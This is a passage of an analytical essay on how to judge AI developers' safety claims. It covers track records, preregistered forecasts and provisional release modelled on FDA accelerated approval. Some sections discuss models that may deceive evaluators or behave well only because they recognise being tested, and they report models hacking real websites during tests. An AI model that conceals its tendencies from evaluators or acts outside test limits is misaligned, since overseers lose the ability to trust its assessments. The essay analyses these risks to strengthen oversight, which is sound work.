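Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) raises the opposite difficulty. His character Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think so. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he seems irrational to trust it. An engineer with an unfailing instinct for unsafe models would be in the same position until somebody checked her past predictions. Other people would then have good evidence for trusting her, even if nobody could explain how she did it.

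Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised another objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). The process that produces a belief can be described in many ways, some broader than others. The process behind a developer's claim about a new chatbot might be described as "reading 500 test conversations", "this company's safety review", or "predicting how a strong model will behave from how weaker ones did". These could have very different success rates. An evaluator who chooses the description after seeing the results can make almost any claim look reliable or unreliable.

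### What a track record is worth

Suppose the evaluator has settled on a description and wants to know whether a developer's method is careful or careless. For illustration, let careful developers' claims be right 99% of the time and careless developers' claims 90%. The strength of the evidence from each outcome is the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. A success favours "careful" by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, and a failure favours "careless" by 0.10 / 0.01, or 10 to 1. If the outcomes are independent, the evaluator multiplies the ratios, so twenty successes favour "careful" by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1.

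| Record | What it favours | Probability that the developer is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One success | Careful, 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| Twenty successes | Careful, 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| One failure | Careless, 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Nineteen successes and one failure | Careless, 1.6 to 1 | 38% |

One good outcome is almost no evidence that a developer was careful, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to grade a single claim by its outcome. A failure is much stronger evidence of carelessness, and it would take 25 successes to outweigh one. Even so, a failure doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful developer who makes twenty such claims has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong.

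Track records also build up slowly. A developer that makes five major safety claims a year needs four years to make twenty. Each success is also weaker evidence of care when failures are rarer. If careful developers are right 99.9% of the time and careless ones 99%, twenty successes favour the view that a developer is careful by only 1.2 to 1. Reaching 6.7 to 1 would take about 210 successes, or 42 years at the same pace. Catastrophes ought to be rarer still, so successful claims about them would be even weaker evidence.

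Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the claims were independent. Twenty claims that share a mistaken assumption about monitoring may all be wrong together, so the evaluator learns much less from them than from twenty independent claims.

The record may also need correcting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which the company's models had hacked real websites during tests. The fourth case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company discovered it only in August. In the table, a developer moves from the second row to the last if one of its twenty apparent successes turns out to be a failure.

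### Whether a deceptive model's system card would look different

Defenders of judging by outcomes can also question the evidence available at release. That evidence supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false, and some tests may not meet that condition.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which looked for deception, hidden goals and similar problems. A critic asked whether a company that had unknowingly released a deceptive model would have published much the same document. The critic suspected that Anthropic had tested successive versions during training and used the results to guide the training. The final version would then be bound to pass, but it might have learned to behave well only in situations resembling the tests, or it might have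 behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, an evaluator starts out 95% sure that a model is safe, and a safe model would pass the alignment assessment 95% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the evaluator's confidence to 99.7%. If a deceptive model would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 95.3%. The system card would show the same clean result in both cases.

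Members of the team behind the assessment disputed parts of this criticism. They said that they hadn't trained the model hard against the assessment or meant the assessment as a complete argument for the model's safety. They had also examined early versions of the model, and thought that a deceptive one would probably have slipped up at some stage. One of them added that Claude Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to fake good behaviour consistently. He also invited sceptics to look for important misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which would test the method by later outcomes. The critic also doubted that the model was deceptive, but based this partly on using it since its release.

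Developers can measure how well their tests distinguish safe models from unsafe ones without waiting for a disaster. They can train a model to misbehave and see whether the testers catch it. Anthropic cites such experiments in its August 2026 risk report and argues that the bad behaviour they produced was not subtle and would have been easy to detect. But a flaw that researchers plant may be more obvious than one that arises by accident. Anthropic also says it became less confident in its argument after a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz traces the hack to failures at OpenAI.

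The critic's question also applies to outcomes. A model that behaves well in tests because it expects misbehavior to be caught may behave well for its first year in use for the same reason. A year without incidents would then be about as likely with a deceptive model as with a safe one. Outcomes have an advantage over tests only where ordinary use exposes the model to opportunities or pressures that the tests didn't.

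### Arguing from earlier models

In practice, developers use past outcomes mostly as evidence for their next claim. In its August report, Anthropic has to address the possibility that a new model has undetected dangerous tendencies that appear in many situations. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely partly because it trained earlier models in similar ways and never saw such tendencies, which it believes it would have noticed.

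Anthropic combines the argument from earlier models with its experiments on deliberately misaligned models, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment of them. It judges that each of the four grounds makes the danger "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining grounds is sensible if they can fail separately, but the argument from earlier models and the alignment assessment both assume that a model couldn't have hidden its tendencies, so one mistake could undermine both. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may be better at hiding things than it believes. Mowshowitz accepts much of the argument from earlier models but fears that Anthropic relies too heavily on part of it.

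Outside reviewers have relied on the same kind of experience. METR (2025), reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't make obvious. METR still considered this unlikely, because of its experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

The inference is strongest when the new model can do little that the old ones couldn't. Anthropic used it in the system card for Claude Opus 5. The company had rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low, and it gave Opus 5 the same rating because the new model was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. This is reasonable, but it relies on the evidence behind the earlier rating. If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may have repeated the mistake with Opus 5.

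A developer can also state in advance when its conclusions about one model will apply to a later one. Anthropic (2025) set such conditions in its pilot report. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic therefore needed a new argument for those two models, although failing the conditions did not mean they were dangerous.

Good behavior by earlier models may not predict how a much more capable model will behave, depending on why they behaved well. They may have shown no sign of deception because their training gave them no inclination to deceive, or because they couldn't have done it without being noticed. If training explains their record, that is some reason to trust a more capable model trained in the same way, but if they merely lacked the ability to hide deception, their record is no reason to trust a model that can.

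Anthropic's 2026 reports show how soon this can matter. According to METR (2026), Anthropic claimed in February that any model it trained under its current practices "in the near future" was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. By April it had Claude Mythos Preview, which was far more capable than its predecessors, and it rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its August report covered another new model, Model 2, which Anthropic said was a smaller step up from Mythos Preview than Mythos Preview had been from Claude Opus 4.6. Experience with Mythos Preview is therefore a better guide to Model 2 than experience with Opus 4.6 was to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also warns that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in which case that experience could mislead even after a small step.

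An evaluator using a track record should ask whether the earlier models ever had both the ability and the opportunity to do the harm in question. If they had both and didn't do it, their record is informative. If they lacked either, the evaluator has to rely on tests of the new model, including tests of how well it can conceal its reasoning.

### Disasters from which nobody can learn

Judging by outcomes works best for harms that are frequent and small. If a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, its developer can count the mistakes, correct its claim and do better next time. A pandemic that a model helped someone start would also be a reason to re-examine a claim of very low risk, but too late to protect the people who died.

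The track-record calculation does not work for a disaster that would kill everyone. Anyone alive to examine the record will find no such disaster in it, whether the developers were careful or reckless. Given a living observer, a clean record therefore has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses and favours neither. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), where "anthropic" refers to observers, not the company. Some philosophers disagree and count their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

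Other dangerous industries deal with rare disasters partly by studying near misses. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has looked for "precursors", lesser events at nuclear plants that could have led to reactor core damage. It generally counts an event as a precursor if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. This gives inspectors far more outcomes to learn from than meltdowns alone would. AI developers could treat unauthorised access to outside systems in the same way, and Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August.

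Near misses help in judging the risk only of disasters that tend to be preceded by smaller failures. A reactor's valves sometimes stick whether or not a meltdown would follow, but a model that could wait to act until it was likely to succeed might produce no near misses.

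## The view that claims should be registered as forecasts before release

A developer that writes "harmful answers are rare" in a system card can decide later what the claim meant. If users report forty harmful answers in the first month, the developer can say that forty in several million conversations is rare, that most of the answers were merely rude, or that the users were trying to provoke the chatbot. Any of these replies may be fair, but a claim that allows all of them is hard to prove wrong. Critics can likewise treat a single bad answer as a refutation.

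The third position is that outcomes may count for or against a safety claim only if, before release, the developer recorded the claim, how to measure it, and what result would count as a pass. Making such a dated record before anyone sees the results is called preregistration.

### Prediction and accommodation

The philosophical case for this view comes from an old dispute about scientific evidence. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to. Predictivists think that data support a hypothesis more strongly when it predicts them than when it accommodates them.

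The philosopher Imre Lakatos built this idea into his account of good science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of beliefs that its supporters always keep and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when results don't fit. These adjustments are acceptable if they lead to predictions of new facts, and the programme does well if some of those predictions come true. A developer could treat "our safety training works" as a hard core and blame each failure on unusual users or rare languages. By Lakatos's test, such an explanation is acceptable only if it leads to new predictions. For example, if rare languages are the problem, harmful answers should be much more common in Welsh than in English, and the developer can say so before checking.

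Other philosophers have denied that prediction has any special value. John Maynard Keynes called its virtue "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger. A guess made without such a reason gains nothing from coming first. If Keynes is right, a developer that has run only ten tests can't strengthen its claim by registering it.

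Most predictivists now defend a weaker thesis, that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue. Patrick Maher illustrates this with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because she seems to have a reliable method.

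A shorter run of ten tosses shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that one person in 1,000 can really foresee tosses, and that everyone else guesses. A guesser gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, so the probability that someone who succeeds has a real method is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.51

For someone who merely recites the ten results after seeing them, the probability stays at 0.001.

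John Worrall thinks the order of events is only a clue to how the data were used. Many theories leave some numbers open, and scientists use data to fill them in. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support the calculated wavelength, provided there is independent reason to accept the wave theory, but they don't support the theory itself. If the theory with that wavelength also gives the right result for a single slit, that result does support the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that Maher's coin example, properly analysed, gives timing no importance of its own.

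Worrall sees nothing wrong with fitting a number to data. A developer that watches its filter for a year and reports that the filter blocked 70% of weapons requests may have an excellent estimate. But it can't also cite that year's data as evidence that it understood the filter at release, because it needed the data to arrive at the number.

A different danger of accommodation is overfitting. Data contain random error, and a theory that matches them too closely partly matches the error, so it will do worse on new data. A developer would make a similar mistake if it wrote a separate rule for each of the 200 attacks in its test set. Its filter would block all 200 but perhaps very few others. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

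They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny bases her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees everything first and fits her theory to all of it. If anyone can inspect both theories, they can check for overfitting directly, using a measure that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score means the model should predict new data better. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log probability of −20, and a wavy curve with nine has −16. The line scores −22 and the curve −25, so the line should predict better although the curve fits better. When people can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. Once they know the scores, it no longer matters that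 Penny predicted and Annie accommodated.

This suggests that a successful registered forecast would be most useful to people who can't examine the evidence behind a claim. METR could judge Anthropic's private evidence about automated research directly, but members of the public couldn't, just as someone who can't see Penny's theory can't judge it directly.

Dellsén points out an advantage of accommodation, which is fitting a hypothesis to data that already exist. People who have announced a prediction have a motive to manipulate the data to match it, a motive they would not have had if they had collected the data before forming the hypothesis. A developer that registers a forecast should therefore let someone else score it.

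### A sample registration

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for registering evaluations of AI systems. The evaluators first state the purpose of the evaluation, then choose their methods, decide how they will analyse the data, and write a project plan. Before collecting any data, they submit the plan to a repository that records the date, and they may keep it private or make it public. After analysing the data, they file a final report alongside the plan. They may depart from the plan as long as they explain the departures in the report.

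The sample entry below, with invented details, is for the chatbot whose developer claims that harmful answers occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. It follows the eight questions on AsPredicted, a registration website. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapted these questions for experiments with language models.

| Question | The developer's entry, dated 20 February |
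|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No. Public release is on 1 March. Reviewers found no harmful answers in 500 test conversations. |
| Hypothesis | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations contain a harmful answer. The developer gives an 85% probability that the chatbot will pass. |
| Measure | The number of sampled conversations with an answer that breaks the attached harm policy. An outside auditor's staff read them all, and a second reader checks each one marked harmful. |
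| Conditions | The public version, with its usual filters and settings. |
| Analysis | Pass: 4 or fewer harmful conversations. Fail: 17 or more. Undecided: 5 to 16. |
| Exclusions | Conversations held by the developer's own staff. Attempts to trick the chatbot stay in. |
| Sample size | 100,000 conversations, which the auditor draws at random from the first 90 days. |
| Other | If the developer replaces the model early, the auditor samples the conversations held up to that day. The new model needs its own entry. |

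The entry settles in advance whether provoked answers count, which the developer could otherwise have disputed later. The pass mark also makes it unlikely that a chatbot over the limit would pass or that one under it would fail. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the auditor would expect to find ten harmful conversations in the sample. The chance of finding four or fewer would be only about 3%, as would the chance of finding 17 or more.

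The developer can also calculate how likely a good chatbot is to pass. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would pass only 44% of the time, and the result would almost always be undecided otherwise. One with a rate of 1 in 50,000 would pass 95% of the time. A developer that wants a clearer answer can ask for a larger sample, but it has to do the calculation before the results come in.

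The 85% allows an evaluator to score the developer's confidence as well as its claim. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that gives its chatbot an 85% chance of passing scores 0.0225 if the chatbot passes and 0.7225 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, honest probabilities get better average scores. A developer whose evidence makes success 60% probable can expect an average score of 0.24 if it says 60%, but 0.36 if it says 95%.

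A single score still depends heavily on luck, because the overconfident developer would get an excellent score of 0.0025 whenever its safeguard worked. Scores are also little help in judging forecasts of catastrophes, since forecasts of 0.1% and 5% both score almost perfectly as long as no catastrophe happens. Registered forecasts are most informative about events that happen often enough to be counted, such as harmful answers or successful attempts to get past a filter.

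### Choices made after seeing the data

Psychologists took up preregistration after learning how easily honest-looking research can produce false results. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers analysing random data with no real effect. A single standard test should give a false positive 5% of the time. These simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, adjust for gender, or drop an experimental condition. With all of this undisclosed flexibility in analysis, they got a false positive 61% of the time. Each choice might look reasonable in a published paper, and readers would never learn about the alternatives.

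Researchers can also present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. The psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) called this "HARKing", for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A developer could do this by measuring forty kinds of misbehaviour, finding that a new model had improved on six, and announcing that its training had targeted those six. With forty comparisons, some improvements are likely to appear by chance.

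AI testers have at least as much freedom as psychologists in how they analyse their results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a study of whether models behave differently inside a scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, collecting about 60,000 scored answers. One scaffold, which breaks a question into parts, lowered the measured safety rate by 7.3 percentage points. The other two lowered it by 0.8 points each. Gringras had registered in advance that he would treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, so he could not have chosen that margin to fit the 0.8-point results.

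He also found that seemingly minor measurement decisions could change the results. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks he compared. Scoring refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. A developer that tried both methods and published the better result could make a model look safer without lying.

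In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, which ordinary registration doesn't require. The journal also agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers carry out the plan properly, so they have much less reason to want a positive result. For a safety claim, an outside reviewer could approve the measure and pass mark before testing, and the developer could commit to publishing the score. Carro and colleagues note that review also discourages people from "registering" a study they have already finished, because the reviewers may ask for changes.

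### The record in psychology

The best-known comparison, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), suggests that registered reports make a large difference. It examined 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Part of the gap may have other causes. Researchers choose the format themselves, and may choose it for ideas they doubt. More than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. But even in the registered reports of original research, the data supported only half of the hypotheses. It is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96% of the time, so many failures must go unpublished or turn into successes during analysis.

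In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) later tried to show the benefits of preregistration. Four laboratories had discovered 16 effects and tried to replicate them. The paper reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited careful methods that included large samples and preregistration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then pointed out that the team had not registered the analysis behind this result, although the paper said it had. The project had originally set out to study whether effects shrink when researchers repeat an experiment.

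*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The team accepted that its statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the editors' other criticisms. It had registered the individual experiments, and the error concerned the larger claim built on them. A developer could make the same mistake by registering each of its tests but not how it would combine the results into a claim of "very low risk". The paper passed peer review despite these errors, which suggests that registration protects readers only if somebody compares it with the published claim.

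Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, doubt that preregistration is worth much even when researchers do it properly, because it does nothing to improve a poor theory. They argue that if a theory clearly implies a prediction, readers can see this without consulting a registry. If the connection is loose, a successful prediction is weak evidence for the theory, whenever the researcher made it. The critics are right that registration can't replace testing, since a developer can register a guess that comes true without having had good grounds for it. But their argument assumes that readers can examine the reasoning behind a claim, which isn't always possible with safety claims.

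Mark Rubin raises a similar objection in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020). He argues that other kinds of openness can serve the same purpose. Researchers can share their data and show whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses, and readers can judge the argument for a hypothesis without knowing when somebody thought of it. Gringras registered his study but also did something like this, checking his results under many combinations of analytic choices. Rubin's alternative may be enough for a developer that publishes its test data, but developers that keep their data secret can't offer it, so they have more reason to register.

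### Registration in AI evaluation

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses it. OpenAI also made a forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour that people could check after release. Most work so far consists of proposals and reporting standards.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under one criterion, a developer must state what results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the criterion would give full credit to a developer that admits it registered nothing. Readers would at least know from this admission that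 the developer could have chosen its pass mark after seeing the results.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which an invented developer sends its conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. It will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
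- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that a safe release needs stronger safeguards.

The developer registers the rule for combining the results as well as the individual marks, which would avoid the mistake in the retracted replication paper. The standard also requires developers to predict how much the model's performance might improve in three to six months as people find better ways to use it, and anyone can compare that prediction with what happens.

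*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published test results in a common format. The system can give only limited help with registration. Its reporting framework includes preregistration, but the cards draw mainly on material that is already public, which leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries. In the paper's survey of more than 100,000 results, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, which shows how rarely anyone checks a developer's figures. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

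A forecast can be scored before release. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, proposes "prediction evaluations". A regulator uses a developer's test results to design new tests. The developer reads a description of these tests but can't run them. It predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares the predictions with what the model does. If the developer predicts little better than chance, the regulator might demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

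This would produce a track record much faster than waiting for safety claims to succeed or fail. A developer could answer 100 yes-or-no questions in an afternoon. If half of the correct answers were "yes", a developer that guessed would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting 65 or more right. But if the model failed 95 of the tasks, anyone could score 95% by always answering "no". Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model. It is also uncertain how well someone who can predict test results can predict behaviour in ordinary use.

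Thomas and colleagues tried registering a study before the model it would use existed. They were concerned that researchers who use language models to classify data can keep rewording the instructions until the model gives the answer they want. Ordinary registration doesn't prevent this, because a researcher can test different wordings on an existing model before registering. Under the group's protocol, the researcher registers the instructions and a rule for choosing among future models, then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards.

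Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on tasks with known answers. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, when reviewers had no public chatbot to write them. Any set-up that labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written counted as manipulated. In 17 of 23 cases, the same set-up no longer gave the false result on the next model. In a second task, which involved food diaries, this happened in 32 of 44 cases. They then registered their own experiment and waited for a new model. Six of the seven set-ups that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on the new model.

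Developers could adapt this idea to safety claims by registering a test and pass mark for a model before training it. This would stop them from choosing a test after seeing that the finished model does well on it. They could still train the model to do well on the registered test, so an outsider should keep the exact questions secret. The protocol also let through about a quarter of the misleading set-ups, because some biases persist from one model to the next and registration does not correct them.

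### Secrecy, changing models and moving thresholds

Publishing a test's details can be dangerous if they reveal how to make a weapon or defeat a safeguard. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would add a statement to the public report. This deals with most of the problem, but leaving details out can also reveal information. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, warns that omitting dangerous research from a public registry could show a novice where to look. If researchers register a study and then don't publish it, people may guess what they found. The post concludes that a full registry probably isn't worthwhile, but its proposal covered research across the whole field. Registering a developer's forecasts about its own models would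 be a much smaller undertaking.

Secret registrations create a different problem, because a developer could file ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Whoever holds the registrations must therefore be able to disclose how many forecasts the developer filed, even if the contents stay private.

Developers may also replace models faster than anyone can score them. Thomas and colleagues counted releases from four companies over about ten months, and found that a researcher who registered on a random day would have had a median wait of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. Such frequent releases suit their protocol, but a developer's 90-day forecast could outlast the model it covers. The sample entry scores the old model up to the day it is replaced, but if developers replace models every few weeks, the samples may be too small to support any conclusion. Carro and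 colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit evaluations on very short timelines. Registered plans can also contain mistakes. Gringras found that some of the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, actually tested factual knowledge. He added a proper sycophancy test in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a control, so readers can see what he changed.

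A registration is of little use if its pass mark is vague. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is vague even though it specifies a factor of two, because it leaves open which measure of progress to use and when AI began to contribute much. A registered version would name the measure, the start and end dates of the comparison period, and the calculation. When a judgement can't be reduced to a formula, a developer can still name in advance the experts who will make it and the question they will answer.

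Pass marks can also be precise but far too easy. A developer could register a forecast that fewer than 1 in 10 conversations will contain a harmful answer, then announce a success when it is met. Critics can at least object before release, when the developer can't yet point to a good result. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the plan would be a stronger protection.

A developer may also change a threshold just before it would apply. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it planned to use for its next, more dangerous class of models. The standard no longer required protection against theft by some employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. About a week later the company released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the timing. The new standard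 may have been more realistic, but outsiders had little time to debate it before it took effect.

California law now requires large developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. A developer could change a threshold, release a model, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. A registry could set a stricter rule that applies a new threshold only to models the developer hasn't begun to test. For any model already in testing, the developer would have to report the result against the old threshold, even if it also explained why it preferred the new one.

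## The view that release can be provisional, with proof required later

Registering a forecast settles how to score a safety claim, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model before the results arrive. Developers can test some safeguards properly only in use, so waiting doesn't always help. Hired testers can attack a weapons filter for a month, but they can't match the ingenuity of millions of users, or show how quickly the developer's staff will notice a new kind of attack and repair the damage.

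Defenders of provisional release would let a developer release a model on partial evidence if the developer says what evidence is missing and promises to supply it by a certain date. The developer of the weapons filter might write that the filter blocked 99% of 20,000 test requests, that nobody knows how well it will withstand weeks of determined attack, and that an outside team will measure this on the live system by 1 September. The developer would also commit to restricting the model if the filter blocks less than 95%. The evidence at release can support this statement because it is a weaker claim than "our filter works". An evaluator can later check whether the developer produced the missing evidence on time and acted on it.

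The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved drugs on similar terms since 1992, so there is a long record of how such promises turn out.

### Accelerated approval

A drug company normally has to show that its product helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, which can take many years for slow diseases. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. In cancer trials this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The surrogate has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company generally has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if it does, and can withdraw the approval if it doesn't. According to Healio's *Confirmatory study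 delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), patients get these drugs about three years sooner than they otherwise would.

Many tests of AI models are surrogates too. Nobody can ethically ask novices to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so testers measure how well the model answers virology questions and infer how much it would help a novice. Such inferences can be unreliable even in a mature field. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the association between common cancer surrogates and patients' survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

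### What became of the approvals

*30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that favours the pathway, covers every accelerated approval up to the end of 2024. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) follows the cancer approvals granted up to 2022. AJMC, a health-care publication, reported on 50 products for other conditions. The two larger counts treat each approved use of a drug separately.

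| Accelerated approvals | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1992–2024 (344) | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) |
| Cancer, 1992–2022 (167) | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) |
| Other conditions (50) | 19 (38%) | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |

Most of the unresolved approvals were recent. Of the 110 in the first row, 87 were less than five years old and 23 were older. For the cancer drugs, the median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

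Conversion to regular approval doesn't always mean that a drug has been shown to help patients. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them, but only 43% had been shown to improve survival or quality of life. One reason is that many confirmatory trials measure another surrogate. An AI developer could similarly promise evidence about real misuse and then deliver a second benchmark score.

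The early evidence can also be poor by the pathway's own standards. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general found cause for concern in 3 of 24 approvals. The FDA had granted all three despite objections from its reviewers or outside advisers. In two cases, it had considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan, a kind of flexibility that preregistration is meant to expose.

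Still, Naci and colleagues estimate that older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, gained 76,164 years of life from cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Three approved uses accounted for 68% of the gain. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, and 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what people would lose if an AI developer waited another three months.

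### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women, in which fewer of those who took it delivered before 37 weeks. The trial wasn't designed to test whether their babies were healthier. The FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* explains that the agency thought later delivery was reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and that no other approved treatment existed.

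Makena's confirmatory trial was already running, having started in November 2009. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the last patient visit came almost nine years later. The original deadlines for the company's two follow-up studies were 2016 and 2018, and both slipped by two years. AMAG, which bought the drug in 2014, sold more than $1 billion worth in the meantime.

In March 2019 AMAG announced that the trial had failed. It had enrolled more than 1,700 women, and those given Makena didn't have healthier babies than those given a placebo. They didn't deliver later either, so the surrogate effect had also disappeared. That October an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and AMAG asked for a hearing. Covis then bought AMAG and defended the drug at the hearing in October 2022.

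Witten (2023) summarizes both sides' arguments in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. Covis said that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and that Makena might still help a high-risk group. It proposed to narrow the label and keep selling the drug during another study. The drug centre had looked for a benefit in the groups specified before the trial and found none. It also objected that Covis had chosen its high-risk group and a new way of measuring benefit after seeing the results.

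All fifteen voting advisers agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies. Thirteen thought the evidence as a whole didn't show that Makena prevented early births, one thought it did, and one abstained. Several pointed out that the drug hadn't been proved useless either, and one, Dr Ellenberg, said they were "basically back to square zero". The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new trial.

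The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, twelve years after approving it and four years after the follow-up trial failed. The withdrawal doesn't make the 2011 decision a bad one, because the agency had claimed only that a benefit was likely enough to justify early access, and it had a randomised trial to support that claim. The long delay after 2019 is harder to defend.

### The 2022 reform

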